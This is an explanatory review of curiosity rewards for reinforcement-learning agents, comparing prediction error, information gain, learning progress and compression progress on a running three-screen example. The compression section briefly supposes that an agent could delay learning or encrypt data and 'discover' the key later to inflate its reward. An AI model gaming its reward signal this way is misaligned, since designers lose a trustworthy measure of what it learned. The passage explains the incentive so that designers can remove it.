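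But an unlearned pattern produces the same errors as noise. Before the network learns the pattern screen, its best guess is also 0.5 and its squared error is also 0.25. If the variance output adjusts before the prediction does, the agent gets no reward for the pattern and may leave before learning it. The method therefore assumes that the network can distinguish noise from patterns it hasn't learned yet. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this, and that the estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which an exploring agent is bound to meet.

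In their tests, the agent still outscored ICM, RND and plain pixel prediction in both games when a random photograph was available at the press of a button. Without the photographs, ICM and RND did better. In these games they set η to 2, so the reward subtracts twice the estimated variance. Once the network has learned how noisy a transition is, this penalizes the agent for taking it, which could deter the agent from a noisy route that leads somewhere useful.

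They also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An ICM agent with no task reward kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' locations or the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. Subtracting the noise improved coverage but lowered the score.

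### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) ask whether the agent can make sense of an outcome after seeing it. Suppose a player bets that a hidden die will show 6, and loses. She could not have predicted the loss, but she can infer from it that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. That fact and the rules fully explain the loss, so it doesn't mean she has more to learn about the game.

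Their method has a generator, which takes what happened as input and produces a summary Z of the luck involved. A reconstructor then predicts the outcome from the earlier state, the action and Z, and its error forms one part of the reward. Z could eliminate this error by copying the outcome, so the other part of the reward measures how much Z reveals about the state and the action. Real luck reveals nothing about them, so on static, Z can hold the coin flip and both parts fall to zero. On the pattern, the next bit depends on the position in the cycle, so copying it into Z reveals something about the position. The reward lasts until the reconstructor learns the sequence.

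Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward vanishes once the networks reach their best settings, provided they can represent the world's true rules. Another network estimates how much Z reveals, and its estimate tends to be too low. If this network is too weak to detect the link between Z and the state, the method will treat a difficult but learnable pattern as random.

The researchers added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity system that rewards prediction error, and tested it in a small maze with no task reward. When doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore kept doing nothing. The noise also badly hurt RND's exploration, but the hindsight agent explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new one. With sticky actions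 and no task reward, BYOL-Explore got stuck almost immediately, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two performed equally well.

Their results in Bank Heist are harder to interpret. The hindsight agent scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, and Jarrett and colleagues treat the score as a measure of exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a trapped agent can score higher than one that explores, so the score alone doesn't show which agent escaped the noise. The results in Montezuma's Revenge are better evidence because they are counts of rooms visited, although they come from only three runs.

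## How can an agent be rewarded for learning?

When an agent learns, its beliefs about how the world works change and its predictions get better. Information gain rewards the change in beliefs, and learning progress rewards the improvement in predictions. Both rewards shrink to zero for a fair coin once the agent has learned that the coin is fair, whereas the surprisal of each flip stays at 1 bit.

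### Changes in belief

Suppose the agent gives each possible set of rules θ a probability, p_old(θ) before an observation and p_new(θ) after it. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

information gain = sum over θ of p_new(θ) × log [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)]

The gain is zero if the observation changes nothing, and it grows as the new beliefs move further from the old ones. On the screen that is equally likely to be blank or static, a 1 brings a gain of 1 bit because it proves the screen is static, and the agent gets no further reward for watching after that. A 0 only raises the probability of blank from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. The average of the two gains, weighted by their probabilities, is the same 0.31 bits as before.

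An agent can gain information from an observation even if it becomes less certain. For example, an agent that is 80% sure it is seeing static becomes only 67% sure when a 0 appears, but it still gains 0.07 bits because its beliefs have changed.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 to judge how much an experiment reveals. Itti and Baldi later called it Bayesian surprise and found that it attracts people's attention. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) traces its use as a reward to a 1995 paper by Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Elmoznino and colleagues treat it as the ideal reward for exploration, because it leads the agent's beliefs to the true rules as fast as possible. But calculating it exactly requires updating the probability of every possible set of rules, which is rarely feasible.

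VIME approximates it for a neural network. An ordinary network has one number for each weight, while VIME's world model has a bell curve for each, with a mean μ and a spread σ. After each step, the program works out how the new observation would shift these curves, and the reward is the total divergence between the new curves and the old ones. For a weight whose spread stays the same, the divergence is:

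(μ_new − μ_old)² / (2σ²)

A shift of 0.1 therefore counts 100 times as much when σ is 0.1 as when σ is 1, because a smaller σ means the agent was more certain of that weight. The method treats the weights as independent, which keeps the sum simple but makes it less accurate. It also divides each reward by the typical size of recent ones, so rewards stay on a similar scale as learning slows.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated tasks that gave a reward only at the goal. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a running robot had to move five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached it in most cases. In the valley task, a wide range of weights for VIME's bonus worked well.

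This doesn't show that information gain beats novelty. *VIME* rules out a simple table of visit counts because the table would need 10^26 entries for a walking robot described by 26 numbers, each divided into 10 ranges. However, an agent can give similar states the same short code and count the codes. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports that this method matched VIME in the valley, did worse with the running robot, and did better in a harder task where a swimming robot collects apples and avoids bombs.

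### Disagreement between models

A cheaper stand-in for information gain is to train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used the variance of the predictions as the reward:

r_intrinsic = average over models of ‖prediction − mean prediction‖²

The idea is close to information gain, which also depends on disagreement between hypotheses. The next bit has a 0 chance of being a 1 under the blank hypothesis and a 1/2 chance under the static hypothesis. If both hypotheses gave the same forecast, the agent could not use the bit to tell which was right.

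On static, models that learn well all come to forecast 1/2, so the reward for disagreement disappears even though each model keeps making errors. If the static is treated as flips of a fair coin, and each model estimates the probability of heads from its own n flips, the variance of their forecasts is about 0.25/n. After 100 flips the variance is about 0.0025, while the squared prediction error is still about 0.25.

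Disagreement works as a reward only if the models start out different or learn from different samples. Five copies of the Laplace rule from the three-screen example would all start with a forecast of 1/2 and update it identically. Their disagreement would always be zero, so the agent would get no reward for the pattern. Neural networks usually differ because they start with different random weights, but they can still make the same wrong prediction.

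Plan2Explore, a system from 2020, uses disagreement between models to choose where to explore next. It simulates possible futures in its world model and trains its policy to reach places where it predicts the models will disagree. An agent that computes its bonus only after an observation must first reach such a place by chance.

### Improvement in prediction

Learning progress is measured by how much the agent's predictions improve, not by changes in its beliefs about rules. Schmidhuber's 1991 system, built from four networks, switched from rewarding prediction error to rewarding improvement. It estimated how reliable its own predictions were, and its reward was the expected rise in that reliability. In a short history of this work, Schmidhuber writes that curious learners lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort.

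The three screens show how learning progress differs from information gain. The table shows how watching each cycle affects an agent that uses Laplace's rule. Learning progress is the average surprisal in that cycle minus the average surprisal in the next. Information gain is the divergence between what the agent believes about each position's bias before the cycle and after it, if it starts by treating every bias as equally likely.

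| Cycle watched | Pattern: learning progress | Pattern: information gain | Static: learning progress | Static: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.415 | 0.279 | −0.085 | 0.279 |
| 2nd | 0.170 | 0.104 | −0.019 | 0.243 |
| 3rd | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.001 | 0.202 |

*Bits per step. The static columns are averages. Both rewards are always zero on the blank screen.*

The learning progress over a whole run is the surprisal at the start minus the surprisal at the end. On the pattern screen, it is 1 bit per position. On static, the expected surprisal starts at 1 bit, rises to about 1.10 and returns to 1, so the total is zero. An agent rewarded for learning progress therefore has a reason to watch the pattern but not static.

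Information gain favours static here because the agent doesn't know the coin is fair. Mixed flips keep shifting its estimate of the bias, while each repeat of the pattern mostly confirms what it already believes. By the hundredth cycle, static still yields about 0.007 bits per step, compared with less than 0.0001 for the pattern. The agent is learning the coin's exact bias from static, but this knowledge hardly improves its predictions. The gain fades, so the agent won't keep watching static indefinitely, as it would if it were rewarded for surprisal.

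### The robot in the playground

An agent can also mistake a change of activity for progress. If it watches static and then turns to the blank screen, its surprisal drops from 1 bit to 0, although it has learned nothing. It therefore has to compare errors it made in the same kind of situation.

In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner published an experiment in which a robot worked out these kinds for itself. The robot, a Sony dog on a baby's play mat, could turn its head, bite, bash and make sounds. It had toys around it and a second robot that answered its calls. Its memory began as a single region that held all its experience. When a region grew too full, the program split it in two so that each part held more similar experiences. Each region had its own predictor and its own record of errors, and the robot usually chose an action from the region where the error was falling fastest. It sometimes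 acted at random so that it could find other regions where the error was falling.

The robot's behaviour went through stages that nobody had programmed, from undirected movement to using particular actions on the objects that responded to them. Once it could predict an activity well, its prediction error stopped falling and it moved on. It also made no lasting progress on activities it could not learn to predict.

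*Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots* describes a later robot arm that plans ahead for this kind of reward. The arm tries an action with an unknown outcome when it expects the result to improve its confidence in a prediction. If it has already learned every outcome in its current setting, it plans a series of actions to reach another setting where an unknown outcome is likely.

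### Why progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is often a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose surprisal varies by about 1 bit from step to step, and the agent compares the average over n steps with the average over the next n. The difference then has a random error of about √(2/n) bits. If the true progress is 0.01 bits, the agent needs 20,000 steps in each average to make the error as small as the progress, and by then the model has changed again.

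The agent can reduce this noise by testing the old and new models on the same data. But it must save the old model, update it, and test both versions. Doing this separately for every observation in a 1,000-step episode takes 1,000 updates, and the agent needs many episodes to learn a policy.

Researchers also disagree about whether to reward a fall in performance. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, point out that an agent's errors can rise because it has forgotten a skill or because the task has changed. A signed measure, which counts a decline as negative progress, would drive the agent away from the task just when it should practise again. They prefer to reward the size of the change in either direction, and cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a task change. They concede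 that learning progress has no standard formula.

Taking the absolute value has a drawback they don't discuss. On static, the average surprisal rises by about 0.10 bits and falls by the same amount, so the agent earns about 0.21 bits per position instead of zero. In any single run, random variation also raises and lowers the measured error, and every change counts as progress.

### Learning without retraining

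*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, a 2026 study by Elmoznino and colleagues at Google, tries to remove the repeated updates. An in-context learner is a sequence model that improves its predictions by reading more of a history, without changing its weights. The researchers first train it on many environments in which actions are random, then freeze it. They can then compare its predictions with and without an observation in the history to find out what that observation taught it.

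They consider three main rewards for an observation s that follows the history h:

- Surprisal is −log p(s|h), as before.
- The look-back reward is the rise in the log probability of s itself if the model could take s into account before predicting it. This is a form of learning progress.
- The look-ahead reward is the rise in the log probability of everything that comes later when s is in the history, compared with when s is masked.

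The names "look-back" and "look-ahead" are not the researchers' own. On the three screens, the look-back reward starts at 0.415 bits for both pattern and static, because it tests the forecast on the same bit that just changed it. The look-ahead reward tests the forecast on other bits. Over 100 cycles, the look-ahead reward for each bit in the first cycle is about 0.99 bits for the pattern and averages about −0.007 bits for static.

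### What the predictions can't reveal

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for every reward computed from finitely many of the learner's predictions about parts of the actual history, there is an environment in which the reward's average differs from the information gain. These environments have some randomness, and what happens next depends on the current state.

The proof uses a light that is either on or off and switches with probability θ at each step. Suppose a reward depends only on single switches. In one world, θ is known to be 0.25. In another, it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.49. The chance of a switch is 25% in both, so the learner makes the same prediction and gets the same average reward. But the learner can learn nothing about θ in the first world, while the first step in the second has an expected information gain of 0.27 bits.

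A reward based on longer sequences can distinguish these two worlds. However, the probability of any sequence of Q observations depends only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on, up to the power Q − 1. Two different sets of beliefs about θ can share all of these averages and still differ in information gain, because the entropy of a switch isn't a polynomial in θ. So for any fixed sequence length, we can choose another pair of worlds that the reward can't distinguish.

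The theorem rules out an exact match in every environment, and a reward that is slightly wrong could still be useful. The more practical problem is the particular way in which the look-ahead reward goes wrong:

expected look-ahead reward = information gain + carry-over − overlap

The overlap is what the agent would still learn about the rules from s if it already had all the later observations. It disappears as the episode gets longer. The carry-over is what an agent learns about the next state from s even if it knows the rules, and it does not disappear. If a light switches with a known probability of 10%, the agent has nothing left to learn about its rules, but seeing the light's present state still helps it predict the next one. The carry-over is then 0.21 bits at every step. An agent with the look-ahead reward could therefore get stuck watching the light, much as a surprise-seeking agent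 gets stuck watching static.

Leaving a gap between s and the later observations would weaken the carry-over in environments where earlier states eventually stop affecting later ones. Removing it completely would require both the gap and the stretch of observations after it to grow without limit. The learner would then have to predict across a long run of missing states, which sequence models do badly. The look-back reward instead requires applying the model's new knowledge to the old situation, and an in-context learner generally cannot separate its knowledge from the situation.

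### When each action is a separate experiment

These obstacles disappear if the outcome depends only on the action and the hidden rules, and one action doesn't alter the conditions for the next. A chemist who starts each test with a fresh sample is in this position. The carry-over is then zero, and the learner can compute the look-back reward by predicting what would happen if the agent repeated the same action. Averaged over the worlds that the learner considers possible, the two rewards bracket the ideal:

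look-ahead reward ≤ information gain ≤ look-back reward

The look-ahead reward approaches information gain as the episode gets longer, even for early observations. The look-back reward approaches information gain only as the agent runs out of things to learn, when that reward and information gain are both close to zero.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three such settings. In one, the agent had to learn an unknown surface from measurements that were almost noise-free on half the squares of a checkerboard and very noisy on the others. Agents with the look-ahead or look-back reward did as well as agents trained directly on the final test score. The surprisal agent did worse than one that measured at random, and during training the surprisal agent's reward rose while its test score fell.

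The second setting was Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code and learns how many colours and positions are right. The code had seven pegs, each in one of six colours, which made 279,936 possible codes, and the agent had eight guesses. All three rewards worked about as well as training on the task itself. This fits the theory, because surprisal and information gain have the same average when there is no noise. In a noisy version, the game replaced one colour in the agent's guesses with random colours before giving feedback. The surprisal agent then did worse than random guessing, while the others still did well.

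In the third setting, Alchemy, the agent had to discover how potions change stones. The surprisal reward again worked without noise, but did worse than random play when noise was added. The look-ahead reward gave the best result in the noisy version.

These experiments support the positive result, but they provide little evidence about robots or video games, where each action changes what the agent can do next. The learner also trained on random actions, so its predictions may become unreliable when a curious policy leads to unusual histories. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large language models often approximate the ideal Bayesian learner poorly. WorldLLM, another attempt to use a language model as a world model, has some of the same problems.

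### Do people follow learning progress?

People seem to use something like learning progress, although not on its own. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, and guessed which of two foods it liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes that nobody could learn to predict. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free choices, and their pay did not depend on how well they did.

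The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other group no goal. The first group spent 37% of its time on the random family, well above the 25% expected if it had divided its time equally, so a goal of learning was not enough to keep people away from noise. The other group spent 23% of its time on the random family and 33% on the easiest one.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of a family depends on two numbers:

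appeal = w_PC × percent correct + w_LP × learning progress

Percent correct is measured over the last 15 turns with that family. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the scores in the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights w_PC and w_LP vary from person to person. For more than 70% of players in each group, the model with both measures fitted better than a model with either one alone, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

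Players guided mainly by learning progress were less drawn to the random family than players who mainly sought out low scores. They were also more likely to master all three learnable families (64% compared with 35%). This doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers didn't assign anyone a strategy, and people who learn quickly also see more progress to follow.

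The measure is also noisy. Someone who guesses at random will get scores in the two parts that differ by about 14 percentage points on average, just by luck, so the random family appeared to offer some progress. This should have made it harder to detect people using progress to avoid noise, which makes the difference between the two kinds of player more striking.

Other experiments found similar behaviour. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds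 played a touchscreen game of hide-and-seek. They too preferred characters that were newer and offered more learning progress, and children with a stronger interest in progress tended to learn better.

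## What does it mean to reward compression?

An agent can also learn from observations it already has, as when the robot replaces most of its door recordings with one short routine. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that a curious agent should seek savings of this kind. His design has four parts:

1. The agent stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.
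2. A compressor looks for regularities in the history and uses them to encode it in fewer bits.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives the number of bits saved as its intrinsic reward.
4. A controller, the reinforcement learner that picks the actions, tries to maximise this reward. It therefore learns to look for data that the compressor can't shorten yet but soon will.

If h is the history so far, and p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after it learns, the reward is:

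r_intrinsic = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here C(p, h) is the combined description length of the compressor p and the history h encoded with it. The old and new compressors must encode the same history, so that merely switching screens doesn't count as progress.

Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain has room to store everything it observes. If half of its 10^14 synapses hold 6 bits each, it can store 3 × 10^14 bits. Over a life of 3 × 10^9 seconds, that is 100,000 bits per second, about enough for a film of reasonable resolution. This estimate of capacity doesn't show that brains keep such a record.

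The compressor runs in its own loop, partly while the agent "sleeps", and encoding a long history twice takes time. The reward may therefore arrive long after the action that produced the useful data, which makes it hard for the controller to learn which action led to the reward.

### The three screens in bits

Suppose the agent has watched each screen for 100 cycles, or 800 bits, and an instruction to repeat a sequence a given number of times takes 20 bits. The blank screen then takes 21 bits to describe, 1 for the digit and 20 for the instruction, and the agent knows this description from the start. The pattern takes 800 bits to describe until the agent discovers the 8-bit cycle, and 28 bits afterwards.

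| Screen | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward for compressibility | Reward for compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 21 | 21 | 779 | 0 |
| Static | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern | 800 | 28 | 772 | 772 |

*Compressibility is the 800 raw bits minus the length after learning.*

The discovery brings a reward of 772 bits, but only once. Another 100 cycles of the pattern add no reward, because the old compressor already handles them. Static brings no reward because there are too few short descriptions for most random sequences to have one. In any fixed code, fewer than one in 500 sequences of coin flips can be shortened by ten bits or more.

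The size of the reward depends on what the agent knew before. An agent that had already used Laplace's rule on the pattern would have compressed the record to about 53 bits, not counting the program that keeps the tallies. Finding the cycle would then save only about 25 more bits.

The reward also depends on when the agent discovers the rule. After three cycles the raw record is 24 bits long, so a 28-bit description saves nothing. After four cycles it saves 4 bits, and an agent that found the rule then would get no further reward from the pattern. So the formula gives a reward of 4 bits for a quick discovery and 772 for a slow one. A controller that could influence when the compressor works would have a reason to accumulate data first, or even to encrypt some data and "discover" the key later. Scoring every improvement on a fixed audit set of test data that the agent has no part in choosing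 would remove this incentive.

### Why the observer has to be limited

The shortest possible description of a record is the shortest program that prints it, and the length of that program is the record's Kolmogorov complexity. A compressor that always found this program could never compress its stored data any further. No such compressor can exist, because no general method can find the shortest program for every record. Every real agent therefore has a compressor that misses some regularities, and the agent earns its reward when the compressor finds one of them.

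Under this reward, what counts as interesting depends on the observer. The digits of π give no reward to an ideal compressor or to a learner that only counts how often each digit appears. A learner that searches through short programs might get a large reward from them, if it can search far enough. Schmidhuber accepts that a weak compressor will miss many patterns, and that the controller will then stop putting effort into them.

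Limited computing power is also Schmidhuber's reason for building in curiosity. In theory, a universal reward-seeker could work out whether exploring helps it earn task reward. But the proofs that such systems are optimal ignore slowdowns by a constant factor, which may be huge. He argues that an agent with a fixed budget of, say, ten trillion operations per second shouldn't have to use them to rediscover something so generally useful.

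### Old data and new data

Learning progress, measured as the fall in surprisal from one cycle to the next, requires new observations. Compression progress compares two encodings of the same observations, so an agent can earn it without observing anything new.

The test uses old data, so the compressor's own length has to count towards the compressed size. Otherwise an agent could earn a reward just by memorising the flips on the static screen. A reward for better predictions of new data doesn't need this correction, because memorising old flips doesn't help predict new ones.

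The two rewards also depend differently on how long the agent has watched. On the pattern screen, surprisal can fall by at most 1 bit per step, however long the agent has watched. Compression progress multiplies the improvement per step by the length of the record, so a small regularity in a long record can earn more reward than a striking one in a short record.

A shorter description of the past may also be useless later. If the pattern screen switched to a new sequence just after the agent had found the old one, the agent would still receive its reward of 772 bits. Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. This is usually reasonable, but the reward is computed only from old data, so it doesn't depend on whether the assumption holds.

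### The dark room

The table shows why the reward has to be for progress in compression. An agent rewarded for compressibility would prefer the blank screen, which scores 779 bits to the pattern's 772, and its total reward would keep growing as long as it watched. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) warns that such an agent might stay inactive in front of either noise or uniform darkness, though by the table's figures only darkness would keep it there.

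Critics raise the same objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. According to this theory, living things act to keep their surprise low. Strictly, they minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. It seems to follow that an animal should find a dark, quiet corner and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*.

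Thornton, the information theorist of the three, presents a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise by how often raw sensations occur, the dark room is always its best choice. If it can measure surprise against any interpretation of the world at all, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory becomes true by definition.

Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. In a dark room the sensations s hardly vary, so their entropy H(s) is low, but an agent minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. For example, if an agent's model assigns a 1% chance to total darkness, being in the dark gives the agent 6.6 bits of surprisal, however steady the darkness is. Animals that evolved to expect a lively world will therefore leave the room, while cave-dwelling species, which evolved to expect the dark, will stay.

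This answers the objection for an animal with fixed expectations, but a learning agent could get used to the dark. Friston compares the room to an empty football ground, which surprises a spectator until he finds an explanation, such as having come a day early. So the agent's expectation of a lively world must be hard for experience to overwrite, like an animal's need for food. In the same conversation, Clark worries that the principle fits too many ways of life to explain much about any one of them.

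Sun and Firestone later revived the objection, arguing that the usual replies risk making the theory untestable. They add that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which bring no obvious practical benefit even in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer that an agent must minimise the free energy it expects over a long future. This quantity includes a term that rewards information gain, so the agent will accept some surprise now to avoid more later. They say this makes testable predictions, for instance about eye movements, but concede that it may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They also describe the free-energy principle as a framework that cannot be tested by itself, which concedes much of Sun and Firestone's complaint.

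Another reply is that agents leave dark rooms because they are optimistic about what is outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* argues that this is unconvincing, because by the same reasoning an agent that seeks out dark rooms would also count as optimistic about them.

Schmidhuber's agent leaves a dark room as soon as it expects more compression progress elsewhere, because darkness offers it none. It doesn't need to expect a lively world to do this. But if it had brought a thousand unsorted recordings of doors, it could work on compressing them in the dark room as well as anywhere else.

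### Compression in practice

Re-encoding a whole history takes time proportional to its length, so no agent can do it at every step. Schmidhuber notes that all of his systems up to 2002 used only parts of the history.

The 1995 system rewarded information gain, which can be measured in bits saved. If a forecast probability moves from 1/2 to 2/3, and the new forecast is right, a code based on it uses an average of 0.08 fewer bits per observation than a code based on the old one. This saving equals the divergence between the two forecasts. But a system that only adjusts probabilities cannot find the program that generates the digits of π.

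For that reason, he built another system between 1997 and 2002 from two opposing modules that could write programs. One module proposed a program as an experiment and bet some of its reward on the outcome. If the other accepted the bet and predicted a different outcome, they ran the program, and the winner received reward from the loser. Each module could therefore gain only from regularities that its opponent didn't yet know. Schmidhuber reports that curiosity rewards helped this system and the two before it collect task reward faster.

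*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to a network that must learn many tasks. The network learns from examples rather than by exploring a world. A separate algorithm chooses which task the next examples come from, and its reward is the progress those examples produce divided by the time they take.

One of their rewards, prediction gain, is the fall in surprisal on a batch of examples once the network has trained on that batch. This resembles compression progress with a very short history and no charge for the model's length. It has a known bias:

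expected prediction gain = true progress + variance of the weight changes

Different batches from a noisy task change the network's weights in different directions, so the variance is large. When two tasks produce equal true progress, this reward therefore favours the noisier one. Testing on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but makes each measurement less precise.

Their other main reward, complexity gain, comes from the description length itself. Each weight has a bell curve, as in VIME, and a second one, the prior, that serves as a default. The total cost is:

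description length = divergence of the weights from the prior + surprisal of the data

Complexity gain is the rise in the first term after a training step. It rewards a longer model, but training shortens the total, so the network should add complexity only where this shortens the description of the data by more. A large rise then indicates examples from which the network can generalise. VIME rewards any change in the weights' bell curves, whereas complexity gain counts only changes that take them further from the prior.

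Graves and colleagues compared these rewards in three tests, with ten runs of each:

- **Imitation Bible text.** Eleven sources generated text from the statistics of the King James Bible, each using between 0 and 10 characters of context. More context gives more structure and less noise. Most of the complexity rewards soon settled on the source with the most structure, even though people can hardly tell the sources apart beyond about six characters. Prediction gain moved in the same direction, but more slowly.
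- **Copying.** The network had to repeat a random sequence a given number of times, in 169 versions of increasing length and repetition. The best version of complexity gain, which estimates the rise from local slopes, solved the hardest task about twice as fast as choosing tasks evenly at random. Training on the hardest task alone failed completely.
- **Simple reasoning.** On 20 kinds of question about short stories, the same version was faster than even choice at first and slightly worse later. Prediction gain clearly beat even choice here.

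The Bible test shows a preference for structure over noise, as the three-screen example requires. It doesn't show faster learning, because the quickest way to learn the most structured source is to train directly on it. Complexity gain measured directly, without the estimate from slopes, performed about as well as even choice in the copying test and did poorly on the stories. Graves and colleagues call even choice a surprisingly strong benchmark. None of these rewards re-encodes a stored history, so the results support a relative of Schmidhuber's reward but provide little evidence about the original.

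### Beauty, jokes and laws of nature

Schmidhuber makes a much larger claim for the theory, that it explains essential parts of art, science and humour. He defines the beauty B of something, to a given observer, as minus the number of bits that the observer needs to encode it. (The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign in its text.) Interestingness I is the rate at which beauty rises as the observer learns:

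I = dB/dt

The theory predicts that a face close to the average of those an observer has seen will look beautiful, because it takes few extra bits to encode. The face stays interesting only while the observer is still finding regularities in it. People should avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, and choose something in between. Schönberg's twelve-tone music should appeal more to listeners who have studied its rules, because they can learn to compress it. A joke joins familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits than its parts did separately.

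The savings from compression are easiest to state in bits for science. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that lets us record the motion of every falling apple in fewer bits, and Einstein's theory saves more by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. In Schmidhuber's account, physicists deliberately look for such savings and write down the regularities that produce them. An art lover may enjoy the saving without being able to say which memories became simpler.

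The evidence in *Driven by Compression Progress* is mostly informal. Schmidhuber shows drawings of a face and a butterfly, both built from simple geometrical rules, and reports that people who understand the butterfly's rules tend to like it more. He also recalls grinning in the mirror whenever his juggling improved. He calls this evidence anecdotal and proposes a proper test, in which people would rate their enjoyment while learning to predict sequences. Enjoyment should peak when their predictions improve fastest and vanish when they stop improving. The monster game that Ten and colleagues ran offers some support, since players favoured families on which their scores were changing, but it recorded only what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it.

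The theory is easy to fit to any taste after the fact. If one person loves a song and another hates it, we can say that it offered compression progress to the first but not to the second, whose compressor must have been different. Without an independent measure of what a listener's brain can compress, neither reaction could count against the theory. Thornton's complaint about surprise applies here almost unchanged.

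Schmidhuber also deliberately excludes pleasures from outside the learning process, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss, although such associations may be much of what people mean by beauty. The theory gives no reason to return to a favourite painting unless the viewer has forgotten something or can still find something new in it. It also explains jokes in nearly the same way as art, so it doesn't explain why only jokes make people laugh. Compression progress doesn't always cause laughter, since an accountant who finds that half the rows in a spreadsheet are duplicates makes a lot of progress but probably doesn't laugh.

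*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists compression progress among the intrinsic rewards that researchers use to imitate curiosity, and finds that such methods match biological curiosity poorly. It proposes modeling specific curiosity instead, which Berlyne described as the desire for a particular missing piece of information. Compression progress rewards equal savings equally, whatever the machine learns, whereas someone halfway through a detective story wants to know specifically who did it.

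## How can saving memory and computation be part of the drive?

Compression progress rewards an agent for describing its past in fewer bits, regardless of how long the description takes to find or use. A short program for the digits of π typically has to do a lot of arithmetic before it prints the millionth digit, whereas a stored list gives that digit at once. A real machine has limited time, energy and memory, and its shortest description isn't always the one that uses the least of these resources. Designers can lower the curiosity reward as the agent uses more of them, reward savings in their own right, or have the agent stop from time to time and rewrite what it knows.

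### Charging for what the agent uses

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes an objective with four charges. The agent maximises the expected value of:

sum over steps t of γ^(t−1) × [r_t − λ_O C_O(t) − λ_E C_E(t) − λ_C C_C(t) − λ_M C_M(t)]

Here r_t is learning progress and γ is a discount factor. C_O is the amount of observation data taken in, such as the number of bits read. C_E is the energy used to act, C_C is the computation used, including for reasoning and learning, and C_M is the resources used to keep memories. Each λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of one resource.

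To measure r_t, the agent compares how its models from just before and just after an update predict the same H observations. These observations all come after the update, so memorising old coin flips earns no reward.

Suppose an agent in front of the three screens loses 0.1 bit of reward for each symbol it reads, and loses nothing when it looks away from all of them. On the pattern screen, the first cycle brings learning progress of 0.415 bits per symbol, for a net reward of 0.315. The second brings 0.170, for a net reward of 0.070. The third would bring only 0.093, less than the penalty, so the agent looks away, having learned to give the correct next bit a probability of 3/4. With a penalty of 0.5 bits per symbol, it would never look at the pattern, because even the first cycle would bring less progress than that.

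The penalty for observing has this effect only because the agent can avoid it by looking away. If the agent had to watch one of the screens, all three would carry the same penalty, and its choice wouldn't change. If the penalty is large enough, the agent does best by observing nothing, as if the designer had accidentally put it in a dark room.

The right penalty also depends on how far ahead the agent counts its progress. In the example, each improvement counts once, in the following cycle. If each improvement counted over the next 100 cycles instead, an agent with a penalty of 0.1 would stay at the pattern for about 36 cycles.

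Penalizing the use of memory or computation can also make an agent give up on something worth learning. For example, a learner might make no progress until it spots the repetition at the end of the fifth cycle, when its surprisal drops from 1 bit to 0. A penalty of 0.1 bits per position in each cycle totals 0.5 bits over five cycles, which is less than the 1 bit gained, so watching is worthwhile. But an agent that looks only one cycle ahead expects a penalty and no gain, so it leaves. Even an agent that plans further ahead has to guess that the screen is worth watching, because the pattern looks just like static to it until the fifth cycle.

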